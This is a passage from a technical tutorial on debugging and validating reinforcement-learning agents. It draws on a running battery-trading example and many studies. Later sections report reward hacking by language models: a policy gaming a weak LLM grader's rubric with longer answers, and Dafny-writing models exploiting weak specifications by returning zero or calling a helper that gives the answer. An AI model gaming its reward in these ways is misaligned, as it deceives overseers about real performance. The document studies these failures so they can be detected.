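5. **Two observations and two actions, with a different right action for each observation.** An agent that passes the other probes but fails this one may be matching advantages with the wrong observations.

The first probe that fails shows roughly where to look. Passing all five probes doesn't rule out faults in exploration, reward scaling or the real environment. AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning* offers similar probes for image observations and multiple agents, and recommends a longer debugging guide by Andy Jones.

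Baselines are also useful before training starts. If the simple battery rule earns −€48 instead of €48, the environment may be reversing the sign of the reward, and the learning algorithm can't be the cause because it hasn't run yet. A random policy that almost reaches the hindsight limit suggests that the task is trivial or the reward is wrong.

Training with several different seeds helps to distinguish a bug from bad luck. If a bug-free program fails on 20% of seeds, one failed run is weak evidence of a bug, but five failures out of five would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 tries. Rerunning the same seed can show whether a code change affected learning by accident. On one machine, with a fully deterministic program, a change that shouldn't affect learning, such as a new logging format, should leave the final weights exactly the same.

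PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* also recommends watching the agent, which can reveal bugs and exploits that learning curves don't. For the battery, this means printing the price, charge, action and reward for every hour of a few days. If a bug rewards the agent for selling from an empty battery, the reward curve looks good, but the printout shows the error. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* advises programmers to investigate every time something confuses them, and to expect to be stuck for weeks at a time.

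### Automated diagnosis and faults the curves miss

Software can do some of this checking during training. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that monitors rewards, actions, entropy, weights and other quantities, and warns when they break a rule. For example, the outputs of the agent's network shouldn't change too much between two updates, and exploration shouldn't fall too quickly. Several of the rules come from Jones's guide.

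The researchers collected 11 faulty programs containing 12 known faults from the question site Stack Overflow. The tool diagnosed 10 of the 12 faults, including missing exploration, a target network updated too rarely and a missing end-of-episode signal. It missed a wrong calculation of the discounted reward and a missing activation function. On average it added 16% to the running time. None of the programs was actor-critic. Ten used DQN or a close variant, which have no actor, and one used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. Nearly all of them trained on very simple tasks.

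In a second test, 15 developers looked for five faults that the researchers had put into a small DQN program. They found an average of 0.87 faults in 15 minutes by hand, then 3.13 in ten more minutes with the tool. Everyone worked by hand first, so they already knew the program when they started using the tool, and no comparison group continued by hand. The researchers had also marked where the faults were. The tool probably helped, but the reported ratio of 3.6 is hard to trust as a measure of how much.

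The bigger gap is that Bouchoucha and colleagues didn't measure how often the tool gives false alarms on sound programs. It gave extra warnings on the Stack Overflow programs, and they judged most of them relevant to the known fault. One rule triggers a warning when an agent repeats the same action more than ten times in an episode. A good battery agent might trigger it by buying once, selling once and waiting for the other 22 hours.

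Tools that learn fault patterns from past runs are also seldom tested on programs outside their training data, according to *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026). That study covers deep learning in general, but a developer's new agent is also a program these tools have not seen.

Some faults hardly affect the curves. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO on four simulated tasks while corrupting the data passing between the environment and the training program. They replaced, delayed or rounded observations, actions and rewards, or reported the wrong episode ends. They corrupted a single value in some runs and every value in others.

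The first test for faults used the learning curve, checking whether the return had improved by a set amount. With up to 10% of values wrong, this caught at most one run in ten on any task. Even with every value wrong, it caught only 33% to 48% of runs. Comparing the final return with those of ten clean runs caught at most 21% unless every value was wrong. When the fault set every reward to zero, the logged return on a pendulum-balancing task was 0, the best possible score, while the policies' actual returns were between −1,196 and −1,639.

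Most of the faults that escaped both checks did little visible harm to the policy. In a separate evaluation, 723 of the 728 runs with such faults scored no more than three standard deviations below the clean runs. The logged numbers could still be wrong, which matters when comparing two methods if only one has the fault. For example, in one mode of Gymnasium 1.3, a widely used environment library, the episode statistics omitted the first reward of every episode except the first one in each environment.

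Gou and Lu's solution is to record every step twice, once at the environment and once in the training program, and compare the two records. This caught all 585 corrupted runs in which they used it and raised no false alarms. It identified the first wrong value each time, and on the pendulum task it added a median of 3% to training time. The perfect score is expected, because the faults were by definition differences between the two records. The comparison can't detect an error inside the environment, because both records would contain the same wrong number. For example, the records would match if the battery simulator rewarded the agent for electricity it didn't have.

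## Overfitting to the training scenarios

A program with no bugs can still produce an agent that does well only on the scenarios it trained on. The usual measure of this is the generalisation gap, which is the policy's expected return on the training scenarios minus its expected return on new scenarios from the same source. For a frozen policy $\pi$ and training scenarios $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

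$$\text{gap}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi, x_i) - \mathbb{E}_x\left[J(\pi, x)\right]$$

where $J(\pi,x)$ is the expected return in scenario $x$, and the second average covers every scenario the source could produce. Nobody can compute that second average, so people estimate it from held-out scenarios. The battery policy that earned €74 a day on training days and €58 on validation days, with exploration off both times, has an estimated gap of €16.

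If the owner had fixed a policy before looking at any prices, its average over the 300 training days would differ from its true average only by chance. Training instead picks the policy for its results on those days. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, show how the possible gap grows with the number of policies to choose from. If returns lie within a range of width $c$ and training chooses among $K$ policies, then with probability $1-\delta$ the gap is at most

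$$c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose daily returns lie between −€100 and €100, and there are 300 training days. At 95% confidence, the gap between a policy's average training return and its expected return is at most about €16 if the policy was fixed in advance, and €34 if it was chosen from a million. With 30,000 training days, the limit for a million policies falls to €3.40. A neural network can represent infinitely many policies, so Wang and colleagues prove other limits for neural networks, which depend on how smoothly the environment and the policy respond to small changes. They treat errors from a changed environment separately, as the next section does.

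### How an agent memorises

Suppose the price on one training day jumps to €300 at 14:00. Early in training, the agent happens to have a full battery at that hour and sells. The sale has a large positive advantage, so the update makes selling more likely in that state. The state includes every price since midnight, and no other day has the same prices to the nearest cent. If PPO trains for 2 million steps, the agent trades each day about 280 times, enough to learn to link a midnight price of €41.37 with a sale at 14:00. On a new day with a similar midnight price, the agent still waits to sell at 14:00, even though the price doesn't jump.

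Several conditions make this easier. With few scenarios, the agent meets each one often. If the battery always starts half full, the agent also meets the same charge levels at the same hours. If the dynamics are deterministic, a memorised sequence of actions earns the same amount every time. The observation may also contain details that identify the scenario but do not affect the reward, such as the cents in a price or the background of a game level. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists map layouts, traffic patterns, the timing of user arrivals and simulator bugs among the things an agent can overfit to.

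The critic can also learn to identify individual training days. Its predictions then closely fit the returns on those days, so explained variance rises along with the training reward, and both look like progress.

Memorising the training days doesn't necessarily make the agent much worse on new days. Suppose the evening price peaks at 18:00 on 60% of days and at 20:00 on the rest, and nothing earlier in the day predicts which. Selling at the peak earns €80 and selling at the other hour earns €50. An agent that always sells at 18:00 averages €68 on both training days and new days. An agent that has memorised the training days earns €80 on them. On a new day it copies the most similar training day, picks the right hour 52% of the time and averages €65.60. Its average profit is €14.40 lower on new days than in training, but €12 of that difference is profit it could never have repeated on new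 days. It earns only €2.40 less on new days than the agent that always sells at 18:00.

### The first train-test experiments

For years, researchers commonly trained and tested agents on the same environments. In 2018, several groups began to measure what this practice had hidden.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs past obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. A program generates each level from a seed, so the researchers could make as many levels as they liked. They trained PPO agents for 256 million steps each on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply. Then they measured each final agent over 10,000 episodes on its training levels and on new ones. They repeated everything five times with fresh training sets, for a small image network and a deeper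 one. These are some of the results, as percentages of levels solved:

| Training levels | Small network: training | Small network: new | Deeper network: training | Deeper network: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

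Choosing among the small-network agents by training reward would have picked the one that did worst on new levels. The agent trained on unlimited levels saw about two million of them, nearly all only once, so its training reward already measured performance on new levels.

The number of training scenarios needed depends on the task and the network. On CoinRun, the deeper network's gap was below 2 points with 4,000 training levels. In randomly generated mazes, a similar network with added memory solved 98.5% of its 8,000 training mazes but only 83.3% of new ones, and the gap closed only with about 128,000 training mazes.

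Cobbe and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap for agents trained on 500 levels. Standard methods from supervised learning helped, including penalising large weights and masking random parts of the image. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more. This fits the account of memorising above, because a random action interrupts a memorised sequence. They expected less benefit in environments that are already random.

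In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) varied only the seeds that set the starting state or the goal, and tested each agent on 100 seeds it had not trained on. A robot arm trained with PPO to throw a ball into a box generalised with five training seeds. When they added four wrong boxes, the agent overfitted even with 100 training seeds. With one training seed in this harder task, test performance improved slightly, then fell as the agent adapted to its one scenario.

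They also found evidence that the form of the observation matters. In a pole-balancing task, agents that received four numbers (positions and speeds) didn't overfit, but agents that received images of the same scene did.

Zhang and colleagues also measured memorisation directly by multiplying the reward in parts of the state space by random factors that stayed fixed for each seed. Agents with one training seed learned the random rewards. Agents with 100 seeds couldn't memorise them all and mostly learned the true reward, except when the random factors covered the whole space.

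*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) tests whether two specialised methods generalise better than plain A2C and PPO, which they build on. EPOpt trains on the episodes with the lowest returns, and RL² gives the agent a memory so that it can adapt to its current environment. The tests use six control tasks with varying physical properties, such as the length of a pole or the friction in a robot's joints. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the six tasks, for the better network design in each case.

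| Algorithm | Trained and tested on one fixed version | Trained and tested on the same range of versions | Tested outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |

Packer and colleagues concluded that the plain algorithms generalised better overall, but the table supports a weaker claim. EPOpt with PPO had the highest success rate within the training range, although it depended on one network design and helped only in the three tasks with continuous actions. EPOpt with A2C and both versions of RL² often failed to learn even the fixed task, so their low scores elsewhere reflect how hard they are to train more than how well they generalise. The more useful result is that agents trained on a range of task versions did well on new versions from that range, without any special method.

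### What later work has added

Recent experiments still show overfitting to the training scenarios. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO agents trained on one fixed environment kept improving there while their returns on altered versions stayed lower. *LegoEnv* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a 27-billion-parameter language model trained with GRPO on 1,516 environments. The pass rate on held-out tasks rose from 37.6% to around 40% by step 40 and then levelled off, while the training reward kept rising.

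People now interpret the gap more carefully. CoinRun became part of ProcGen, a collection of 16 games with generated levels, and the standard test trains agents on 200 levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still follows that protocol. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained PPO on 200 levels of eight of these games and compared the agents with a policy that picks every action at random.

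In Heist, an agent earns 10 for completing a level and 0 otherwise. Agents trained for 25 million steps averaged 6.94 on training levels and 3.00 on new ones, while random play averaged 3.54 and 3.15. The trained agents were about twice as good as chance on training levels but had not measurably improved on new ones. In CoinRun, after 8 million steps, the gap between training and new levels was only 0.02, partly because the agents hadn't learned much. They averaged 5.72 on new levels, against 3.28 for random play, and were clearly weaker than the benchmark's own agents at the same stage.

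How agents choose actions also affects the gap. In Heist at 8 million steps, the gap was 1.54 when agents sampled their actions and 0.71 when they took the most likely one. But agents taking the most likely action did worse than random play on both sets of levels, so their smaller gap isn't a sign of better generalisation.

### Two runs on verified programs

Two projects from 2026 trained language models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks whether a program meets a formal specification for every possible input. The tasks were similar, but the reward curves behaved quite differently. The main runs used GRPO or a close variant, without a critic, so they are evidence only about training and validation reward.

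Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 tasks and held out 265 for validation. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the verifier, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. After finding problems with the specifications, Tan filtered the tasks and repeated the training. The table gives each run's best validation checkpoint and its last one.

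| Run | Step | Training reward | Validation reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 430 | 0.595 | 0.581 | 0.01 |
| Original tasks | 500 | 0.752 | 0.539 | 0.21 |
| Filtered tasks | 120 | 0.197 | 0.247 | −0.05 |
| Filtered tasks | 150 | 0.090 | 0.097 | −0.01 |

Tan reads the end of the original run as overfitting, which is plausible because the model had by then gone through the training tasks 13 times, with eight attempts at each. The fall in validation reward is weak evidence by itself. With one attempt at each of 265 tasks, a single score has a standard error of about 0.03, and 0.581 was the highest of about 100 evaluations, so it was probably somewhat lucky. The gap between training and validation reward grew by more than validation reward fell, but it is also noisy. If each training figure comes from one batch of 16 tasks, its standard error is about 0.10. The validation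 curve was below the training curve on average over the whole run, which supports Tan's reading.

The small gap at step 430 is also limited evidence of real programming skill, because some specifications were so weak that a trivial program passed. One required only that the result be at least zero, so the model returned zero. Another contained a helper function that computed the answer, so the model called it. Tan found these cases among five logged validation tasks, so we don't know how common they were overall. But the training and validation tasks came from the same collection, so a trick that exploits weak specifications can work on both and keep the gap near zero.

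In the filtered run, training and validation reward both fell by more than half between steps 120 and 150, and the gap between them stayed close to zero throughout. Anyone who watched only the gap would have missed the decline.

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models of several sizes, up to 35 billion parameters. Their reward gives partial credit for each part of a proof that succeeds, and the model can revise its program over up to 20 turns. The largest model's success rate on 124 held-out Dafny tasks rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. Ma and colleagues report that training reward and held-out success "move together throughout".

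Ma and colleagues used 626 training tasks, almost the same number as Tan, so the number of tasks can't explain the difference between the two projects. But the models, rewards and number of turns all differed, and the 35-billion-parameter model went through its tasks only about 3 to 10 times. It was also still improving when training stopped, so the curves might have separated later. Still, the run shows that a gap isn't inevitable with a few hundred tasks.

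Ma and colleagues had earlier tried an actor-critic version with otherwise identical settings, in which training reward rose while held-out success fell. They attribute this to what the critic learned rather than to memorising. The reward combined partial credit with large fixed penalties, and they say the critic learned to predict the easily spotted penalties better than the progress of the proof. The policy then learned mainly to avoid penalties. The two curves also measured different things, since a program could earn more partial credit without ever passing the verifier. Measuring the success rate on the training tasks as well would have shown whether the model had overfitted, because a fall in that rate too would mean the cause was the reward or the critic rather than the particular tasks.

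The training setup can also affect whether a gap opens between training and held-out scores. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several ways to train a driving planner. When the planner trained on only one predicted intent per scene, its training score kept rising after its held-out score had peaked and started to fall. This didn't happen when it trained on the full range of intents.

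### Reading the size and trend of the gap

The gap is useful only next to the held-out return itself. Suppose the battery's owner saves four checkpoints, all tested with exploration off:

| Checkpoint | Training days | Validation days | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €60 | €55 | €5 |
| B | €70 | €60 | €10 |
| C | €80 | €61 | €19 |
| D | €85 | €54 | €31 |

Between A and B the gap doubles, but the agent also gets better on new days, so training should continue. From B to C nearly all the improvement is on the training days. By D the agent earns less on new days than it did at C. Choosing the checkpoint with the smallest gap would select A, which earns €6 a day less on the validation days than C. Adding more training days would probably help at this point, while training longer on the same days would not.

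The trend in the gap is easier to trust than its size. Part of the €16 gap may be there only because the training days happened to be more profitable than the validation days, but that part mostly cancels out when the owner compares the gaps at different checkpoints.

The owner can estimate how much of the gap comes from easier training days by running a policy that has trained on neither set. If a fixed trading rule earns €53 on the training days and €48 on the validation days, roughly €5 of the €16 gap comes from easier days rather than memorising. In Keshari's Heist experiment, random play scored 0.39 higher on the training levels, which accounts for only a tenth of the 3.94 gap.

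A small gap can also mean that the validation scenarios are too easy. Suppose one day in ten has an unusual price pattern, and the agent earns €50 less on unusual days it hasn't trained on than on those it has. If it does equally well on ordinary days in both sets, the average gap is only €5, too small to distinguish from the noise. Reporting the unusual days separately would reveal the €50 gap.

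Near-duplicates also hide a gap. If 80% of the validation days closely match a training day, and the agent earns €74 on those and €58 on the rest, the validation average is €70.80, so the gap looks like €3.20 instead of €16. Ma and colleagues designed their split to keep near-duplicate programs on the same side, but each of the 782 programs ended up in its own group, so some near-duplicates may have been on both sides. A second benchmark gives better evidence that their model generalised. After training, it solved all 109 held-out tasks, 62 of which belonged to software projects it had never trained on.

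Comparing training rewards between runs is riskier than comparing them within one run. *CircuitLens* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.18 between training reward and later test accuracy across language-model runs. The runs used different selections of training problems, though, and a model trained on harder problems will get less reward even if it learns more. The result is a good reason not to choose training data by the reward it produces, but it doesn't show that training reward is uninformative when the problems stay the same.

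An agent can do badly in deployment even when the gap is negative, meaning that it scored higher on validation than on training. In *State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klicks, Vržina and François-Lavet (2026) used Double DQN, which has no actor, to train an agent to trade electricity with a pumped-water reservoir, a task much like the battery's. When the agent saw only the reservoir level, the current price and the calendar, it earned 75.3% of the best possible profit on the training years, 2007 to 2009, and 78.9% on the validation years, 2010 and 2011. On prices from 2012 to 2025 it earned 28.8%. Over the same change of period, a simple rule that compares each price with recent ones fell only from 49.7% to 37.4%, so the later market was harder, but not nearly enough to explain the agent's drop. The validation years were too similar to the training years to reveal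 that the agent had learned habits tied to particular price levels and hours of the day.

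## When the simulator or the reward differs from what matters in use

More validation days from 2010 and 2011 would not have exposed the reservoir agent's weakness. Held-out scenarios test a policy on new draws from one source and score it with one reward. If the real environment differs from that source, or the reward differs from what the owner wants, the validation reward has an error that more scenarios don't reduce. For example, if a battery simulator overstates profit by €15 a day, simulating more days won't remove that error.

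### Environments that differ from the training setup

Roboticists call the difference between a simulator and the real world the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes it from the performance gap, which is the difference in one policy's expected discounted return between the two:

$$G(\pi) = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

A policy can work despite a large reality gap. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a robot that plays a tabletop ball game moved its peg about half as fast as the simulated robot did for the same command. A PPO policy trained in the simulator still worked on the real robot.

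The battery's owner could run into several kinds of mismatch:

- **Physics.** The simulator may return all the stored energy when the real battery returns 85%. Buying at €20 and selling at €80 then earns €48 instead of €60.
- **Observations.** The price feed may be noisy or an hour late, so at 17:00 the agent acts on the 16:00 price.
- **Seasons.** A policy trained on winter evenings may trade badly in summer, when solar power lowers midday prices.
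- **Reactions.** Recorded prices can't respond to the agent. One small battery hardly moves the market, but if hundreds of owners run the same agent, their buying might raise the night price by €5 and their selling might lower the evening price by €5. Each then earns €50 instead of €60.

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much a mismatch in observations can lower returns. They trained PPO on the two-legged Walker2d with and without observation noise, and tested both versions at several noise levels. The table gives average returns over 12 seeds.

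| Noise in the test | Trained without noise | Trained with noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,724 | 3,683 |
| 0.2 | 2,522 | 3,036 |
| 0.4 | 938 | 1,304 |

The agents trained with noise did better in the noisy tests, but their training return was 1,424, compared with 3,129 for the others. Choosing by training return would have picked the less robust agents. Zhao and colleagues also compared seven variants of PPO on five tasks with four kinds of disturbance. Training return and robustness were negatively correlated in 18 of the 20 combinations of task and disturbance. With only seven variants in each combination, three of those correlations would pass a conventional significance test, so the general pattern is more convincing than any single correlation.

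In an experiment close to the battery example, Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026, *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection*) trained PPO to run a simulated 10-megawatt-hour battery on New York electricity prices from 2018 and 2019, and chose checkpoints using January 2020. They tested the agent on the following weeks, when the market was normal, and on April to early June, during the pandemic. By then, the average gap between high and low prices within 24 hours had fallen to 27.8% of its training level. For comparison, they ran a planner that used the same price forecasts to plan 24 hours ahead.

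| Controller | Profit per two weeks, normal market | Profit per two weeks, pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | $30.59 | $18.04 |
| Planner | $36.77 | $22.94 |

PPO's profit fell by 41%, but most of that fall probably came from there being less profit available in the market, since the planner's profit also fell, by 38%. If PPO had kept earning the same share of the planner's profit as before, it would have made about $19.08, so only about $1 of the $12.55 drop is specific to PPO. Average profits in the pandemic period varied between PPO's five seeds with a standard deviation of $10.33, so a $1 difference is indistinguishable from noise.

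Changing the forecasts hurt PPO more than it hurt the planner. When Chen and colleagues replaced forecasts based on daily and weekly patterns with forecasts that assumed the latest price would persist, PPO's profit fell from about $18 to $8.91 per week, and the planner's fell from $22.74 to $16.71. The market was the same in both cases, so the drops came from the change in forecasts.

What the agent observes also affects how well it copes with a new market. Klicks and colleagues trained reservoir agents that saw price forecasts or comparisons with recent prices, either in addition to the current price and calendar that the original agent saw or instead of them. The agent that saw everything earned 85.3% of the best possible profit in the validation years, only 6 percentage points more than the original agent, but in the later years it earned 55.6%, which was 27 points more. An agent that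 saw only forecasts and its water level was 24 points behind the original in validation but about 5 points ahead in the later years. Validation profit therefore understated the later advantage of seeing everything and wrongly ranked the agent with only forecasts and water level below the original.

### Whether the simulator still ranks policies correctly

A simulator with inaccurate returns can still help choose a policy if it ranks policies correctly. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, tested this with a small four-legged robot and its simulator. From 2,304 SAC policies trained in simulation, they took ten whose simulated speeds were evenly spaced from 13 to 23 centimetres per second, and ran each on the real robot for ten minutes. All ten walked in the right direction, but the fastest in simulation came sixth on the real robot. Neighboring policies differed by only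 about 1 centimetre per second in simulation, and the robot sometimes got tangled in its cable, so chance may explain part of the change in ranking.

In *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison on a larger quadruped. They trained SAC with either 128 or 8,192 simulated copies of the robot, with physical properties that varied between copies. Performance in simulation was similar, but on the real robot the policy trained with 128 copies was less stable and earned significantly less reward.

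Performance can drop further if the agent keeps learning on the real robot. The agent's critic learned from the simulator, so the actor may exploit predictions that are too high for the real robot. In a reproduction of this problem by As and colleagues, who slightly changed the physics of a simulated race car, the critic's predictions became much too high as performance fell. On three real robots, updating the actor only once for every 20 critic updates, with a lower learning rate, allowed the agents to improve where the ordinary schedule failed.

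Simulators built to match a particular scene have ranked policies more accurately. In *DREAM* (2026), success rates in a reconstruction of the robot's workspace were mostly 7 to 14 points below the real ones, but the three types of policy stayed in the same order. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports that a toy-packing policy peaked at iteration 5,000 and declined by iteration 7,000 in both simulation and reality. Results from a general-purpose simulator matched real results less closely, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.65 on two other tasks.

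A simulator can also make a task harder than it really is. One policy in *X2Real* (2026) placed a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts and none of the simulated ones. In simulation, a failed attempt could fold the legs of the glasses, and the policy couldn't recover from that.

The policies in these three projects learned from recorded demonstrations, so they could not learn to exploit flaws in the simulator. An agent trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator can, which makes good rankings less reliable, though still possible. Grieco and colleagues found that an improvement to PPO carried over from simulation to a real robot arm, where the average reward over 50 target positions rose from about −0.01 to 0.045. They tested one seed per method.

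### Rewards that leave something out

Validation usually reuses the training reward, including any mistakes in it. Suppose each full charge and discharge causes €25 of wear to the battery, and the reward ignores this. A policy that completes one such cycle a day earns €60, or €35 after wear, while a policy that completes three earns €72 but loses €3 after wear. The second policy still has the higher validation reward, however many unseen days are used.

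In their battery experiment, Chen and colleagues compared two planners. One maximised trading income alone, while the other also counted $10 of wear for every megawatt-hour traded. In the pandemic period, the first planner took in about $86 per two weeks before wear, and the second about $50. After subtracting wear, the first lost $686 and the second made $23. Neither planner used reinforcement learning, but an agent trained and validated on trading income would have the same incentive to trade too much.

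Reward gaming, also called reward hacking, means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward is supposed to measure. Verma mentions a language-model run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### How a language model learned to satisfy a weak grader

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured reward gaming over whole training runs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer medical and science questions with no single correct answer. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts the answer should mention. Another language model, the grader, decided which criteria the answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. They trained the model with GRPO, which doesn't use a critic.

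The researchers used a weak grader in one pair of runs and a strong grader in the other. Every 25 training steps, they tested the policy on 300 held-out questions. The training grader and a panel of three stronger models from different companies both scored the answers. The panel was not used in training.

With the weak grader, the grader's scores on these unseen questions rose sharply, while the panel's improved much less and then levelled off. An ordinary validation curve would have shown only the grader's scores. With the strong grader, the two sets of scores stayed close.

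To find out how much of the improvement came from grading errors, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria the grader credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. Their exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

If the grader newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. The table also gives each grader's agreement with the panel's majority on answers from the untrained model.

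| Grader and subject | Agreement with panel | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medical | 92.1% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

A typical error by the weak grader was to credit a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. It also credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. The strong grader made the same kinds of errors in similar proportions, but about one-seventh as many.

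The exploitation rate can rise even if the number of errors doesn't. Once real improvement slows, a larger share of the newly credited criteria may be borderline cases that flip from one checkpoint to the next, and grading errors are probably common among those. But the same effect could occur in the strong-grader runs, and their rates didn't rise.

The panel isn't a perfect reference either. In a separate check of agreement with human experts, where 100 is perfect, the panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, while the weak grader scored 76.3 in one subject and 74.5 in the other. That advantage is smaller than it might appear from the table. Each setting also had only one training run.

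An outside benchmark supports the main result, though. On HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, the medical model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader reached about 0.32 and stayed near that level.

Using a strong grader doesn't fix a bad rubric. The researchers asked the panel of three models to compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader against answers from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something in the answer, so longer answers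 had more chances to earn credit.

Running a panel at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal from the policy. They put the rubric in the prompt, had the model write answers, and measured how much less likely the model was to write those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. It could therefore help decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal a bad rubric, because it measures only how well the model follows the rubric.

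### When the reward is right but the comparison is not

Some tasks have answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result. This removes most grading errors, but researchers can still misjudge how much training helped. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe three common reasons:

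- The trained model gets more attempts, or better sampling settings, than the original.
- Training makes the model answer questions it used to decline, which changes its score even if its knowledge is the same.
- The test problems were in the model's earlier training data.

Tu and colleagues retested 14 published scores of trained models under uniform settings. Eight scores fell and six rose, with an average drop of about 2 points. The largest drop was from 46.7% to 30.9% on a 30-problem mathematics competition, where each problem is worth 3.3 points. These results show how much a score depends on the test settings, but measuring how much training helped would also require retesting the original models. Tu and colleagues cite other studies in which the advantage of trained models shrank or disappeared when the trained and original models got the same number of attempts.

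For the third problem, researchers gave models the first 80% of each question and let them complete the rest. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly answered 58% of problems from an older test set, but none from a 2025 competition. Memorisation is a likely explanation, though the competition problems are also harder.

The best contrary evidence is in the same paper. Tu and colleagues cite a project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for unusually long and reported solutions that repeated sampling from the original model didn't reach. The trained model's six published scores are among the 14 they retested, and these six averaged 60.1% before the retest and 60.2% after. They also found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning, left 81 factual questions unanswered, compared with 480 for the earlier DeepSeek-V3. But on the questions both models answered, R1 was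 still more accurate, at 34.6% compared with 27.5% for V3. Tu and colleagues accept that this kind of training works, but they object to claims about how much it helps that lack these controls.

### Learning the wrong goal from a correct reward

An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with CoinRun, the platform game from the previous section. They trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end, then tested them with the coin somewhere else. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

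This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them towards a goal its designer didn't intend. During training, "get the coin" and "run to the end" earned the same reward, so training didn't favour the intended goal. Validating on thousands of unseen levels wouldn't have revealed the problem if the coin was at the end of those too.

The battery agent could make the same mistake. If evening prices peak at 18:00 throughout the records, "sell at the peak" and "sell at 18:00" earn the same profit. If the peak later moves to 20:00, an agent that learned to sell at 18:00 will still charge on time but sell everything two hours early.

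A few training levels that separate the two goals may not be enough to teach the agent the intended one. Suppose 1% of training levels have the coin somewhere other than the end. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 1% of the average reward, so training may never correct this behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that favors levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. Regret is large in levels where the agent misses the coin, so the agent trains on them often.

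The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average return, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In experiments with small grid worlds, ordinary training on random levels produced this failure. Existing regret-based methods were more resistant, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. The designer still has to include levels in which the intended goal and the proxy goal differ. For example, if the coin is at the end of every possible level, an agent that learns to run to the end rather than to get the coin has no regret.

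### Rare failures behind a good average

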